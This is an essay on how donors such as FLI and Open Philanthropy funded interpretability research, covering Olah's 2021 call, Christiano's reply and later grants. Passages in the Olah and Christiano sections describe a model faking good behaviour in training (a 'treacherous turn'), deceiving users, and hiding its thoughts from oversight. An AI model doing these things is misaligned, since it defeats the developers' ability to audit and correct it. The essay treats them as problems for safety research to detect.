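# Philanthropic funding calls for interpretability research and their effect on who entered the field

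## Funders, funding calls and interpretability before 2021

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the program gives good answers on example data. People can read the weights but learn almost nothing from them about why the network answers as it does. This gap concerns researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, because a system can pass every test of its behaviour and still go wrong in a situation the tests left out.

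Private donors fund part of this research. Since 2021, several of them have done so through requests for proposals (RFPs, or calls), which are public invitations to apply for grants on named topics, and have included interpretability among those topics. Newcomers to AI safety, whether students, career changers or established academics, can also learn from a call which problems somebody is willing to fund.

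### What interpretability researchers look for

*Explainable AI* (Davey, 2017), an interview with the computer scientist Dan Weld, gives an example of an "unknown unknown", an error that a system cannot flag because it detects no uncertainty. If a network learns to label photographs as "dog" or "not a dog" from data in which every dog is brown or black, it may label a white dog "not a dog" with complete confidence.

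Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, a researcher could give the model photographs of dogs of every colour and count its mistakes, but this would reveal a problem with white dogs only if the researcher thought to include them. White-box methods use the model's weights or its internal activity, meaning the values its units, or neurons, take while it processes a photograph.

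A feature is something that the network represents internally. The dog network might have features for dark fur, snouts and floppy ears. A circuit is a set of weights that computes some features from others, such as the weights that add up dark fur, snout and ears into "dog". A researcher who found this circuit could explain the mistake by showing that dark fur counts for so much in the sum that a white dog scores too low. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks in this way, into algorithms a person can understand. Other interpretability work has less ambitious goals, such as mapping the pixels that most affected an answer.

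In real networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, such as dark fur and car tyres. This is called polysemanticity, and it means that researchers cannot simply label neurons one by one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one attempt to solve this problem. It is a small second network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It turns the list of neuron values, x, into a longer list, f, whose entries are mostly zero, and then rebuilds an approximation, x̂, from f. In the standard form, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. If this works, dark fur and tyres end up as separate entries. A person still has to look at the photographs that activate an entry and decide what it represents.

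Two other tools, probes and steering, require the researcher to already have a feature in mind. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input and predicts a property of the photograph, here whether the animal has dark fur. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, though the network may not use it. Steering can test whether it does, because the researcher changes the internal activity while the network runs. If adding "dark fur" to the activity that a white dog produces changes the answer to "dog", that is decent evidence that the feature drives the answer.

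### Calls, unsolicited grants and prizes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, ran an early funding call for AI safety research. After an FLI conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk announced a donation of $10 million, and FLI planned to distribute about $6 million of it. According to FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015), the call opened on 22 January and FLI paid out the money on 1 September.

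The Future of Life Institute (FLI), in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), invited any project that would make AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable, and gave examples from computer science, law, economics and education. FLI expected about half of the money to go to computer science. It also wanted projects that ordinary science funders would pass over, and warned that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and vice versa.

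The Future of Life Institute took applications from universities, other non-profits and independent researchers in any country. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) set no formal qualifications for the principal investigator, the person who leads a project, and applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject. The call capped overhead, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, at 15%.

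FLI reviewed applications in two stages. Applicants for an ordinary project first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words with a draft budget and a CV. Later calls use the term "expression of interest" for this kind of short application, which determines who may send a full proposal. FLI's screening panel invited some applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages, which outside experts reviewed in confidence and a panel of scientists ranked. Typical project awards were to be $100,000 to $500,000 over two or three years. Grantees had to send FLI annual reports, and a committee could renew, reduce, increase or end a grant based on them.

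Funders make unsolicited grants without a public invitation. A researcher approaches a funder, or the funder's staff look for a researcher, and a staff member then investigates that one proposal. This saves a great deal of paperwork but favours people the funder already knows. A call reaches people the funder doesn't know, but many of the applications are wasted. Nearly 300 applicants answered FLI's call, and 37 projects won money, roughly one in eight.

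A funder awards a prize only after seeing the finished work, so it never pays for a failure. Because the researcher bears all the risk, a prize is not much help to a student who needs a salary to begin.

### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy appears in this history more often than any other funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, it has directed more than $4 billion from Tuna and Moskovitz to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes. Outside donors added more than $300 million over about two years, mostly for global health, which suggests that most of the money for AI grants came from Tuna and Moskovitz. It kept the name Open Philanthropy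 until 18 November 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving, saying that it wanted to help more funders increase their impact (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### What the 2015 grants paid for

Open Philanthropy first joined the field's funding competitions as a second donor to the one run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Its staff read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Its account of the grant describes the competition as "the first formal RFP in this field". FLI's own totals differ slightly. *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced about $7 million for 37 teams, while *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

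The overview's short list of computer science topics covered verification, validity, security and control, but not interpretability. Some of the winners still worked on explanation. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 for "Explanations for Complex AI Systems". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*, describes the work, on robots that carry objects and guide visitors around a university building. Veloso's team had the robots log their journeys and turn the logs into plain English, in as much detail as the listener chose. For example, a developer might want to know battery levels, while a visitor might want only the travel time between two offices.

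The grant funded work on a different problem from interpretability, although its summary included a promise of transparency about the systems' "internal state". These robots steered by matching walls to a map and setting motor speeds. Engineers had designed that procedure, so the difficulty was translating known quantities into language, whereas in a trained network nobody knows at the outset what the quantities mean.

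Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University also received $200,000, for a project with both "Transparent" and "Explanation" in its title. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) mostly reports work on detecting anomalies. A classifier trained on a fixed set of categories assigns every new object to one of them, even if it belongs to none. Dietterich's team gave each object an anomaly score and raised an alarm above a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled objects and an estimate of how many of those belonged to no known category. If the estimate errs on the high side, the method guarantees, with high probability, that it catches a chosen share of the unfamiliar objects, such as 99%. This is useful for safety, but it flags unfamiliar objects without explaining how the classifier arrived at its labels.

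One grant did concern the workings of deep networks. According to its summary, "very little is understood about those networks". The investigator proposed to study convolutional networks, then the standard type for recognising images, to learn why training succeeds and how far to trust a given prediction. The plan was to estimate confidence from how far a new image lies from the data on which the network does well. Both questions are closely related to interpretability, but neither is about what features the network has or which circuits connect them.

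Weld, whom Davey interviewed for FLI's series on the grants, had stated aims closer to interpretability. He called understanding and trusting machines "the key problem to solve" in AI safety, and he wanted a second system that would interact with a trained one, learn where it was likely to fail and answer a user's questions about it. As an example of a machine that explains itself, Davey described a classifier that one research group had trained to recognise birds and generate captions, so that it could justify the label "toucan" with a caption mentioning the large, colourful bill. The weakness of this approach is that a caption may be true of the bird and still misdescribe the computation that produced the label.

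The programme also helped to pay for a two-day workshop on transparency, held in May 2016 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of safe AI. Dietterich was one of the twenty participants. In the announcement, the organisers noted "striking advances in communicating the internals of some machine learning systems" and asked how far researchers could increase transparency without losing capability.

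The 2015 grants funded work on explaining AI systems but do not appear to have funded mechanistic interpretability. One likely reason is that they funded rather little deep learning. At the time, Open Philanthropy counted transparency among the directions it found promising, "though with low confidence", and observed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy never had the chance to ask those applicants why, so its explanation is unconfirmed.

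Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the programme after a year and a half. Grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. It was harder to judge how much of this work would have happened without the grants. About eight of the 37 projects would have missed the funding cutoff without Open Philanthropy's money, though FLI might have funded some of them by reducing other grants. Across the whole programme, Open Philanthropy identified nine projects that looked promising and seemed unlikely to have gone ahead without the call, and four others that it thought particularly good for the growth of the field. Another eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and they would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy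 had not evaluated the projects in depth and considered these judgements tentative.

In its F.A.Q., FLI had ruled out "fishing for money", meaning presenting an existing research programme as safety work, and had promised not to fund or renew such proposals. Two years later, Open Philanthropy's main new worry was similar. It was more concerned than before that some proposals addressed safety in name while the researchers carried on with what they would have done anyway. Interpretability is more exposed to this than most topics, because people have many reasons to want to understand a neural network, and a proposal written for one reason can be made to fit another by changing its first paragraph.

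Public funding for research on "explainable artificial intelligence" was also available well before the philanthropic calls of the 2020s. By April 2017, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had a programme that sought AI systems whose decisions users could understand and trust, a more immediate aim than reducing the risks of far more advanced AI. Open Philanthropy thought that interest in FLI's call might have been connected to the programme, but had no specific evidence of a causal link.

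### The Distill Prize and a grant to Montreal

In March 2017 Shan Carter and Chris Olah, researchers at Google Brain, announced *Distill*, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. In it, Carter and Olah (2017) presented human understanding as part of the substance of science. The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning accompanied the journal but was legally separate from it. According to its page on Distill, the prize had an expected award of $10,000 and an initial endowment of $125,000 from Olah himself, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, the AI company DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. From 2018 a committee was to reward work finished before 1 January of each year. Anyone could nominate work other than their own, and according to OpenAI's *Distill*, the work could have appeared in any venue.

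According to Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, the prize rewarded clear communication, so a tutorial on a well-known algorithm would have qualified, as would a discovery about the inside of a network. Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 and took on the administration, hoping to encourage a culture of understanding machine learning systems thoroughly and to meet researchers who could think and write clearly about them. It considered better interpretability a possible benefit over time, but "not a major consideration" in the decision. It estimated that without its money there was a 60% chance that the prize would run just as well, a 30% chance that it would run less well and a 10% chance that it would not happen. It is hard to establish from the public record who won, if anyone did.

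The journal *Distill* probably mattered more to interpretability than the accompanying prize. ML Anthology's *Distill 2018* lists three papers, including "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", by Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and colleagues. Nothing in the prize's terms suggests that it paid for that research.

A much larger sum went to academic AI safety two months after the journal's launch. Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* records an award of $2.4 million over four years to the machine learning laboratory now known as Mila, including $1.6 million for Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal. The stated purpose was technical research on potential risks from advanced AI, with no mention of interpretability or a funding call. Open Philanthropy made other AI grants in these years, so its support for FLI, the Distill Prize and Mila does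 not show how much interpretability research it funded before 2021. It did not itself choose the topics of a competition in any of these three cases, whereas it did for the call it published in 2021.

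## What Open Philanthropy's 2021 call asked interpretability researchers to do

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy opened its own call for projects in AI alignment, the problem of creating AI systems more capable than their designers that still reliably try to do what the designers intended. *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) named four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, techniques for enhancing human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Anyone inside or outside a university could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years. Proposals were due on 10 January 2022, but Open Philanthropy later extended the deadline by a week.

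Open Philanthropy had published an incomplete draft in August and asked for comments on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. In the draft, it offered at most $750,000, set a deadline of 1 December, and allowed project descriptions of up to ten pages, compared with two to five in the final version. The draft application form limited university overhead to 10% of direct costs. Open Philanthropy told one commenter that the call was "an experiment for us" and that it did not yet know whether there would be more.

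Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the call, were concerned with advanced systems built from large neural networks. They saw several ways that training such systems on rewards from human evaluators could go wrong. The evaluators might be unable to judge complicated work, or a system might deceive them. A system might also behave well throughout training and then, in an unfamiliar situation, keep its abilities while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Bergal and Beckstead called this failure "competent misgeneralization" and linked it most directly to interpretability.

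Applicants had to describe the steps of the project, the result they hoped for, and how that result would reduce these risks. Most of the proposal was to cover the steps and the result, but Open Philanthropy said it would examine the explanation of impact critically, a sensible response to its earlier worry about projects that addressed safety only in name. Grantees had to send a three-page progress report every six months. Open Philanthropy eventually recommended about $15.7 million across the four directions, and the interpretability grants went to five academics.

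### Olah's argument from unknown safety problems

Chris Olah, the co-founder of *Distill*, wrote the interpretability text, and Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted it on the forum under the title *Interpretability* so that he would not have to answer comments. By then he had worked on the Circuits thread, a series of *Distill* articles in which researchers at OpenAI analysed the parts of networks that recognise images. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that he also coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from the methods that then dominated the field. Olah was therefore the leading figure in the kind of research that best fitted the funding criteria he wrote.

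Olah divided possible safety failures into known and unknown problems. Developers can anticipate a known problem or see it in a model's behaviour, so testing will catch it and human feedback can probably fix it. An unknown problem is one that nobody thought to test for. For example, the classifier that rejects white dogs has an unknown problem until someone tests it on a white dog.

Anticipating a problem may not be enough either, because a model can behave well on its training data and fail elsewhere. The extreme case is a "treacherous turn", an idea Olah took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The model behaves well during training because it understands how training works, then pursues other goals once training is over. Further tests of its behaviour would not reveal those goals, because the model would behave well on them too.

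Ordinary software also has problems its authors did not foresee. Engineers deal with many of them by reading the code, in reviews and sometimes in systematic verification, which is possible because people can understand code. Olah compared a network's parameters, which are mostly its weights, to the assembly instructions of a complex program, the low-level commands a processor carries out. If researchers could translate the parameters into algorithms people understand, auditors could catch problems in a network as reviewers do in code.

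As evidence that this was possible, Olah cited the small algorithms that the Circuits researchers had read off the weights of image networks, and an analysis of CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text. Most work on bias concentrated on a few categories such as race and gender, but researchers had found neurons in CLIP for many sensitive attributes, including mental health, pregnancy and parental status. They could also trace troubling uses of these neurons. For example, an "Asian culture" neuron raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". This is decent evidence that looking inside a model can reveal concerns nobody had listed. But these neurons responded to things a person can recognise and name, and a plan to deceive the developers might not be as easy to identify.

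A later critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, raises a similar doubt about whether finding circuits in random parts of a model would help to detect deception. Its example is a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, that identifies which person in a sentence is the indirect object. Understanding that circuit perfectly would reveal nothing about whether GPT-2 was honest. The objection is strong against a partial audit, but Olah's plan was for auditors to understand the whole network, or at least every part that mattered for safety, which is why he insisted on methods that could eventually cover all of it.

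He also listed questions about language models that he considered especially relevant to safety. One was whether a model deliberately deceives its users, which he defined in two ways. In the weaker version, the model internally represents a statement as false but produces it anyway. In the stronger version, it also represents another participant in the conversation and aims to persuade them of the falsehood. Olah also asked how language models learn new tasks from examples in their input, and whether this involves "mesa-optimization", in which a trained network itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly one its developers didn't choose.

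### The six requirements, applied to two invented proposals

Olah set six requirements for projects. Two invented proposals show how much they excluded.

In the first, a computer vision group wants to improve saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. The simplest maps show how much the classifier's "dog" score y changes when each pixel xᵢ changes slightly, |∂y/∂xᵢ|, with large values appearing as bright spots. The group plans to make the maps less noisy and run a user study on whether they help people spot wrong answers.

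In the second, a doctoral student wants to explain a group of neurons in InceptionV1, a well-known image classifier from 2014, that seem to respond to floppy ears. She will check whether they do, using photographs and synthetic images designed to activate them. Then she will read the weights that connect them to earlier neurons for fur and curves, predict the effects of editing those weights, and test her predictions.

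| Olah's requirement | Saliency maps | Floppy-ear circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Map the network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand | No. The result is a picture of important pixels | Yes |
| Preferably, understand a narrow part rigorously instead of a whole model loosely | No. The maps cover the whole model loosely | Yes |
| Be able to discover unanticipated algorithms, without assuming what the network computes | In part. A map can highlight a surprising region, but gives no algorithm | Yes, if she lets the weights correct her guess about ears |
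| Work on standard, widely used networks | Yes | Yes |
| Have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding | No | Arguably, if people can describe what most neurons do |
| Plausibly scale to complete understanding, given enough human effort | No. More maps do not add up to an algorithm | Arguably. The effort is enormous but does not grow exponentially |

The saliency proposal fails the first requirement, and better maps cannot fix this. Suppose one network computes y = 2x with a single weight of 2, while another adds two copies of x, each with a weight of 1. The derivative is 2 in both cases, so the networks have identical saliency maps even though they compute the answer differently. Simple maps like these depend only on how the output varies with the input. Calculating them uses the weights, but they contain no more information about the algorithm than a black-box method could in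 principle provide.

The circuit proposal is weakest on scale. Olah (2020) estimated in the slides for a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. If each of the other 7,000 took a researcher two days (an invented figure), one person would need about 60 years to finish, so a large team could do it. Doubling the width of every layer would double the number of neurons to describe and roughly quadruple the number of connections between them. This increase is steep, but it meets Olah's condition that the work should not "explode exponentially".

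These requirements ruled out much of the academic interpretability research of the time. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, saliency was the dominant method in computer vision when Olah introduced his term, although scepticism about it was growing. Language model researchers had a separate community, with a popular workshop from 2018 and a track at a main conference from 2020. Many of them used probes. A project that trained a probe to detect whether a noun was singular or plural would have failed Olah's third requirement, because the researcher picks the property in advance, and his first, because a probe yields no algorithm. Attention maps, which show how strongly a language model draws on each earlier word, describe only one step of the computation. Captions like the one for the toucan would also have failed the first requirement.

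Olah did not exclude any of these methods by name and said he was open to approaches other than Circuits. He knew that he was asking for something unusual, having written in his 2020 slides that reverse engineering networks "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do".

He was this selective because he wanted claims that experiments could refute. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits thread, had described interpretability as a field without agreement on what to study or how to evaluate results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, but neither would establish whether an explanation was true. Claims about small circuits can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights change. However, such claims cover very little of what the model does.

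The call's selectivity also had a drawback, because many researchers who had spent years on probes would have had to propose a different kind of project to qualify. They knew a great deal about how probes mislead, which would have been useful to a programme that aimed to audit language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic researchers moved into language models without engaging the community already there, and that they often reinvented its methods and repeated its debates.

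### Three meanings of "fully reverse engineer"

Olah's "aspirational goal" was to fully reverse engineer one modern network. He wrote that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network, and that showing one could be fully understood might make society much more willing to invest in the work. The text that Bergal and Beckstead posted gives three possible definitions of success.

One definition resembles a proof by induction. In InceptionV1, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and replaces negative results with zero:

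aⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ + bⱼ)

Here the aᵢ are the values of the earlier neurons, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and bⱼ is a constant. The researcher has a theory of what each neuron detects. She assumes her theories about one layer are correct and shows that the weights then produce what her theories predict for the next layer. She starts with the pixels and works through to the final answer. Olah noted that researchers could use the same procedure to verify certain claims about safety. In practice the theories would be approximate, and small errors might accumulate over many layers.

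Another definition requires a theory that explains every parameter. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects wheels and, in the next layer, one that detects cars. The weights between them should be positive only at the bottom of the car detector's field of view, because cars have their wheels at the bottom. Ideally, a researcher could use the theory to predict weights they have not yet looked at, or the effect of changing them. Olah conceded that a change often has complicated effects on the model's behaviour even when one fully understands the part being changed. This limits the test in *Zoom In*, because a researcher may correctly predict how an edit alters a circuit and still fail to predict how the model's answers will change.

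The last definition requires a person to reproduce the network by writing its weights by hand from a theory of how it works, without consulting the original. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah called this "a very high standard for understanding systems". His team had tried it on InceptionV1's curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines at particular angles. Olah wrote a small program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) compared these handmade neurons with the natural ones on synthetic curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of angles and sizes.

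According to Olah, researchers had roughly met all three definitions for these curve circuits. At about 50,000 parameters, they were also the largest circuit that anyone had reverse engineered. He estimated that about 30% of InceptionV1 had been reverse engineered, measured by neuron count, which made it "by far the closest thing" to a fully reverse engineered model. His slides from the previous year gave the same share, though possibly nobody had recounted. They also gave a figure of around 80% for the early layers, which detect simple patterns such as lines and curves, so the remaining neurons were mostly in later layers and probably harder to explain.

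Olah would also have accepted a network designed to be easy to interpret, if it performed as well as an ordinary one and was as easy to train. Even researchers who fully succeeded on one network would still have been far from his ultimate goal, a general method for networks of any size.

### Features, scale and polysemanticity

The research direction closest to existing work was to find more features and circuits. Olah recommended it to people new to the field as low-risk, because researchers who studied unexplained neurons could reliably find something interesting. It would also give them practice with circuits, which he considered a useful check on other interpretability research, where people can end up describing things that don't correspond to anything in the model. He also expected the results to apply to other networks, because similar features often form in different networks. In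 2020, *Zoom In* had reported curve detectors in four well-known image networks, but called its evidence for the general claim "anecdotal".

Scaling to larger models was a separate direction, which Olah singled out as "of particular interest". He considered scale the main weakness of the Circuits approach. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuits. He hoped to close this gap by finding repeated structure that would let researchers explain many neurons at once.

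His main precedent was equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, had found that many neurons in InceptionV1 are rotated, resized or recoloured copies of one another, with weights that follow the same symmetry. If a and b are neurons in neighbouring layers and T is a rotation, then approximately

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The weights between two curve detectors depend only on the angle between them. If two layers each contain curve detectors at ten orientations, there are 100 pairs but only ten different angles between them, so a researcher needs to understand ten patterns of weights.

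Olah wrote that equivariance had, in the best cases, simplified early-vision circuits by a factor of 50. If effort is proportional to the number of parameters, the same simplification would reduce the gap between the curve circuits and GPT-3 from a factor of 3.5 million to a factor of 70,000. Closing the original gap would take nearly four such simplifications multiplied together. Nobody knew whether language models contained anything comparable. The symmetry is also inexact. Olah and colleagues warned that one neuron in a family may have slightly different connections or a small exception, which an auditor who studied only the general pattern would miss.

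Olah thought that modularity, the tendency of some networks to divide into parts with separate functions, might reduce the work of auditing a model. He imagined researchers one day tracing all of a model's social reasoning to 0.1% of its neurons. Any evidence of deception would then be in those neurons, and auditors could ignore most of the others.

The remaining direction was polysemanticity, and Olah used an audit for bias to explain why it matters. An auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron has evidence of bias, but if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it is unclear what she has found. The possibilities also multiply. *Zoom In* points out that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections.

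The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. This is possible because an n-dimensional space has only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. *Zoom In* gives the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects only cars. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can still tell which one is present. Olah asked whether researchers could measure polysemanticity automatically, whether it declined as networks grew, and whether they could "unfold" a network into a larger one whose neurons had single meanings. He also suggested training networks with sparser activity or sparser weights.

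### Christiano's case for small pieces

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, responded about a week later in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (Christiano, 2021). He called his remarks off-the-cuff and said he was not an expert. He agreed with nearly all of Olah's text. He thought the simplest reason to fund interpretability was that it could warn people that a model was behaving well only because they were watching it. He was less sure that interpretability would keep working if developers used it as a training tool, because training a model until it no longer appears to think certain thoughts may only hide them.

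Like Christiano, Olah preferred rigorous work on a narrow part of a model, but he required every method to have a plausible path to a complete understanding and gave special weight to proposals about scale. Christiano thought most researchers should ignore scale for the time being, because the field almost never had a good understanding of anything. He expected a shortage of scalable methods to matter only once the field had good methods to scale.

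He had several reasons for expecting researchers to solve the problem of scale without concentrating on it. In the worst case, he thought, developers could probably automate the literal steps a person takes to understand a network, cheaply enough to apply them to the largest models. People would also learn from each circuit how to understand the next one, and might learn how to write an algorithm for the job. He would want researchers to concentrate on scale if they had explained many small circuits but the work was getting no easier and they were learning nothing general.

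Olah argues that an auditor who understands 50,000 parameters out of 175 billion cannot rule out much, so the safety argument needs methods that reach the rest. Christiano's case depends on the steps being definite enough to automate. If explaining each neuron takes a fresh insight, automation may be as hard as the original problem. Neither had much evidence in 2021, because they had so few circuits to learn from.

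Christiano thought much was missing even from the work on curve circuits. He was most excited by an experiment in which the Circuits researchers set the outputs of the curve detectors to zero, which reduced InceptionV1's accuracy by 3.3%. They then substituted their handwritten version, which recovered half of the loss. He considered this the right kind of test, but had doubts about the result. The sample was small enough that the effect could be noise. Setting neurons to zero might also be unusually harmful to a network, in which case even a crude substitute that got some general statistics right could recover half of the lost accuracy. And curve detectors might be among the easiest neurons to replace.

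Christiano thought more work would give a much cleaner result. The handwritten version ignored colour, for instance, and Olah had avoided looking at the original while he wrote it. This reduced the risk of cheating, but Christiano wanted researchers to study the errors, revise their version and try again. He would also have let them replace a neuron with any efficient function, without copying the network's architecture. The aim would be to match or exceed the original performance.

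Olah's and Christiano's advice differed for someone choosing a first project. Olah suggested finding a new feature or circuit, which was likely to produce a result. Christiano suggested completing the work on the curve detectors, then doing the same for another neuron of similar complexity. He worried mainly that such work would be hard and underappreciated.

He was also sceptical of trying to remove polysemanticity. In a powerful system, he thought, neurons might have so many roles that asking what one of them means would make as little sense as asking what a transistor in a computer means. Researchers could still try to write algorithms that they understood and that performed equally well. He admitted, though, that existing networks had turned out less messy than he would have expected.

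Later work gives each of them some support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders had made it possible to extract features from models with billions of parameters. This was progress on Olah's problem of polysemanticity. The method was close to the "unfolding" he had imagined, and it was applied to large models sooner than Christiano's advice to set scale aside would suggest. But the survey also describes serious faults in the method. Some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The survey still lists incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems, so a long list of extracted features does not yet amount to the algorithms that Olah asked for. It also treats automation as a research programme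 in its own right, as Christiano might have hoped, but says that it needs guardrails.

Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. Nobody had noticed these detectors by examining neurons one at a time. Christiano was right that the work was unfinished, even though in 2021 these were the best-understood circuits in the best-understood network.

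## Who received the 2022 grants and what came of them

Open Philanthropy dated the awards from this call to April 2022 and has revised the public list at least twice since. It first listed 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002 on a page titled *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. After a March 2024 update, the list had 23 recipients and a total of $15,700,072. The Good Ventures page of the same title has the figures from a May 2025 update.

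| Research direction | First version | After March 2024 | After May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Truthful and honest AI | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Enhancing human feedback | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipients named | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Total | $14,459,002 | $15,700,072 | $16,604,737 |

The five people listed under interpretability in March 2024 were David Bau of Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University, Ruth Fong of Princeton, Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto. The first version of the list did not include Ganguli but did include Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, apparently also under interpretability.

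Open Philanthropy originally listed MacDiarmid, Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor without institutions. By March 2024 it had removed all four names without giving a reason. The total had risen, so it may simply have stopped naming individuals. If so, the current list makes the call look more academic than it was.

Open Philanthropy did not publish how much money went to each direction or person. An even split of the March 2024 total would have given the five interpretability researchers about $3.4 million between them. Open Philanthropy capped each proposal at $1 million, so the five probably received no more than $5 million in total, unless it later added to someone's grant.

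### What an acknowledgement can establish

The list also has no project titles, so it doesn't show what the grants paid for. The best public evidence is usually a paper's acknowledgements section, where researchers thank their funders. They have little reason to thank Open Philanthropy for money it didn't provide.

An acknowledgment in a paper is weak evidence of what a grant caused. Academics usually thank every funder that supported a project, whether it paid a student for three years or bought a month of computing. They may have started the work before the grant arrived, and they often don't say which of a funder's grants they mean. Relying on acknowledgments also misses some effects, because a grant may pay a student whose best paper comes out years later, and some people forget to thank anyone.

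### Finding and editing facts in GPT

Bau already worked on interpretability when he applied. In 2020 he and several colleagues had published a method for rewriting the rules inside a network that generates images. The main paper connected with his award, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), applied a similar idea to language models and looked for where in the network a model keeps a fact.

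A GPT model completes the prompt "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" with "soccer". It divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers, producing an internal state for every token at each layer. Attention components update these states with information from earlier tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) update each token's state using only that state.

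Meng and colleagues compared three runs of the model on the same prompt. On the first they let it answer normally and saved all the internal states. On the second they added random noise to the subject's name, "Megan Rapinoe", which made the model get the answer wrong. On the third they kept the noise but restored one saved state, at token i and layer l, and measured how far the right answer recovered:

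effect(i, l) = P(right answer | noise, state restored) − P(right answer | noise)

If restoring a single state brings back "soccer", that state carried the missing information. Meng and colleagues called this method causal tracing. They applied it to 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL and found large effects in two places. One was at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, as expected. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, which they considered a new discovery. When they disabled the MLPs at that token, restoring states in the lower layers helped less.

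They concluded that the middle MLPs work like a lookup table. An MLP receives a representation of the subject and produces facts about it, and attention later copies those facts to the end of the sentence.

To test this, they tried to change one entry in the table. They treated a weight matrix W in one MLP as a memory that turns a key k, such as "Eiffel Tower", into a value v, which holds what the model has learned about the tower. To move the tower to Rome they needed a new matrix Ŵ that turned the key k\* into a new value v\* while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

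Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

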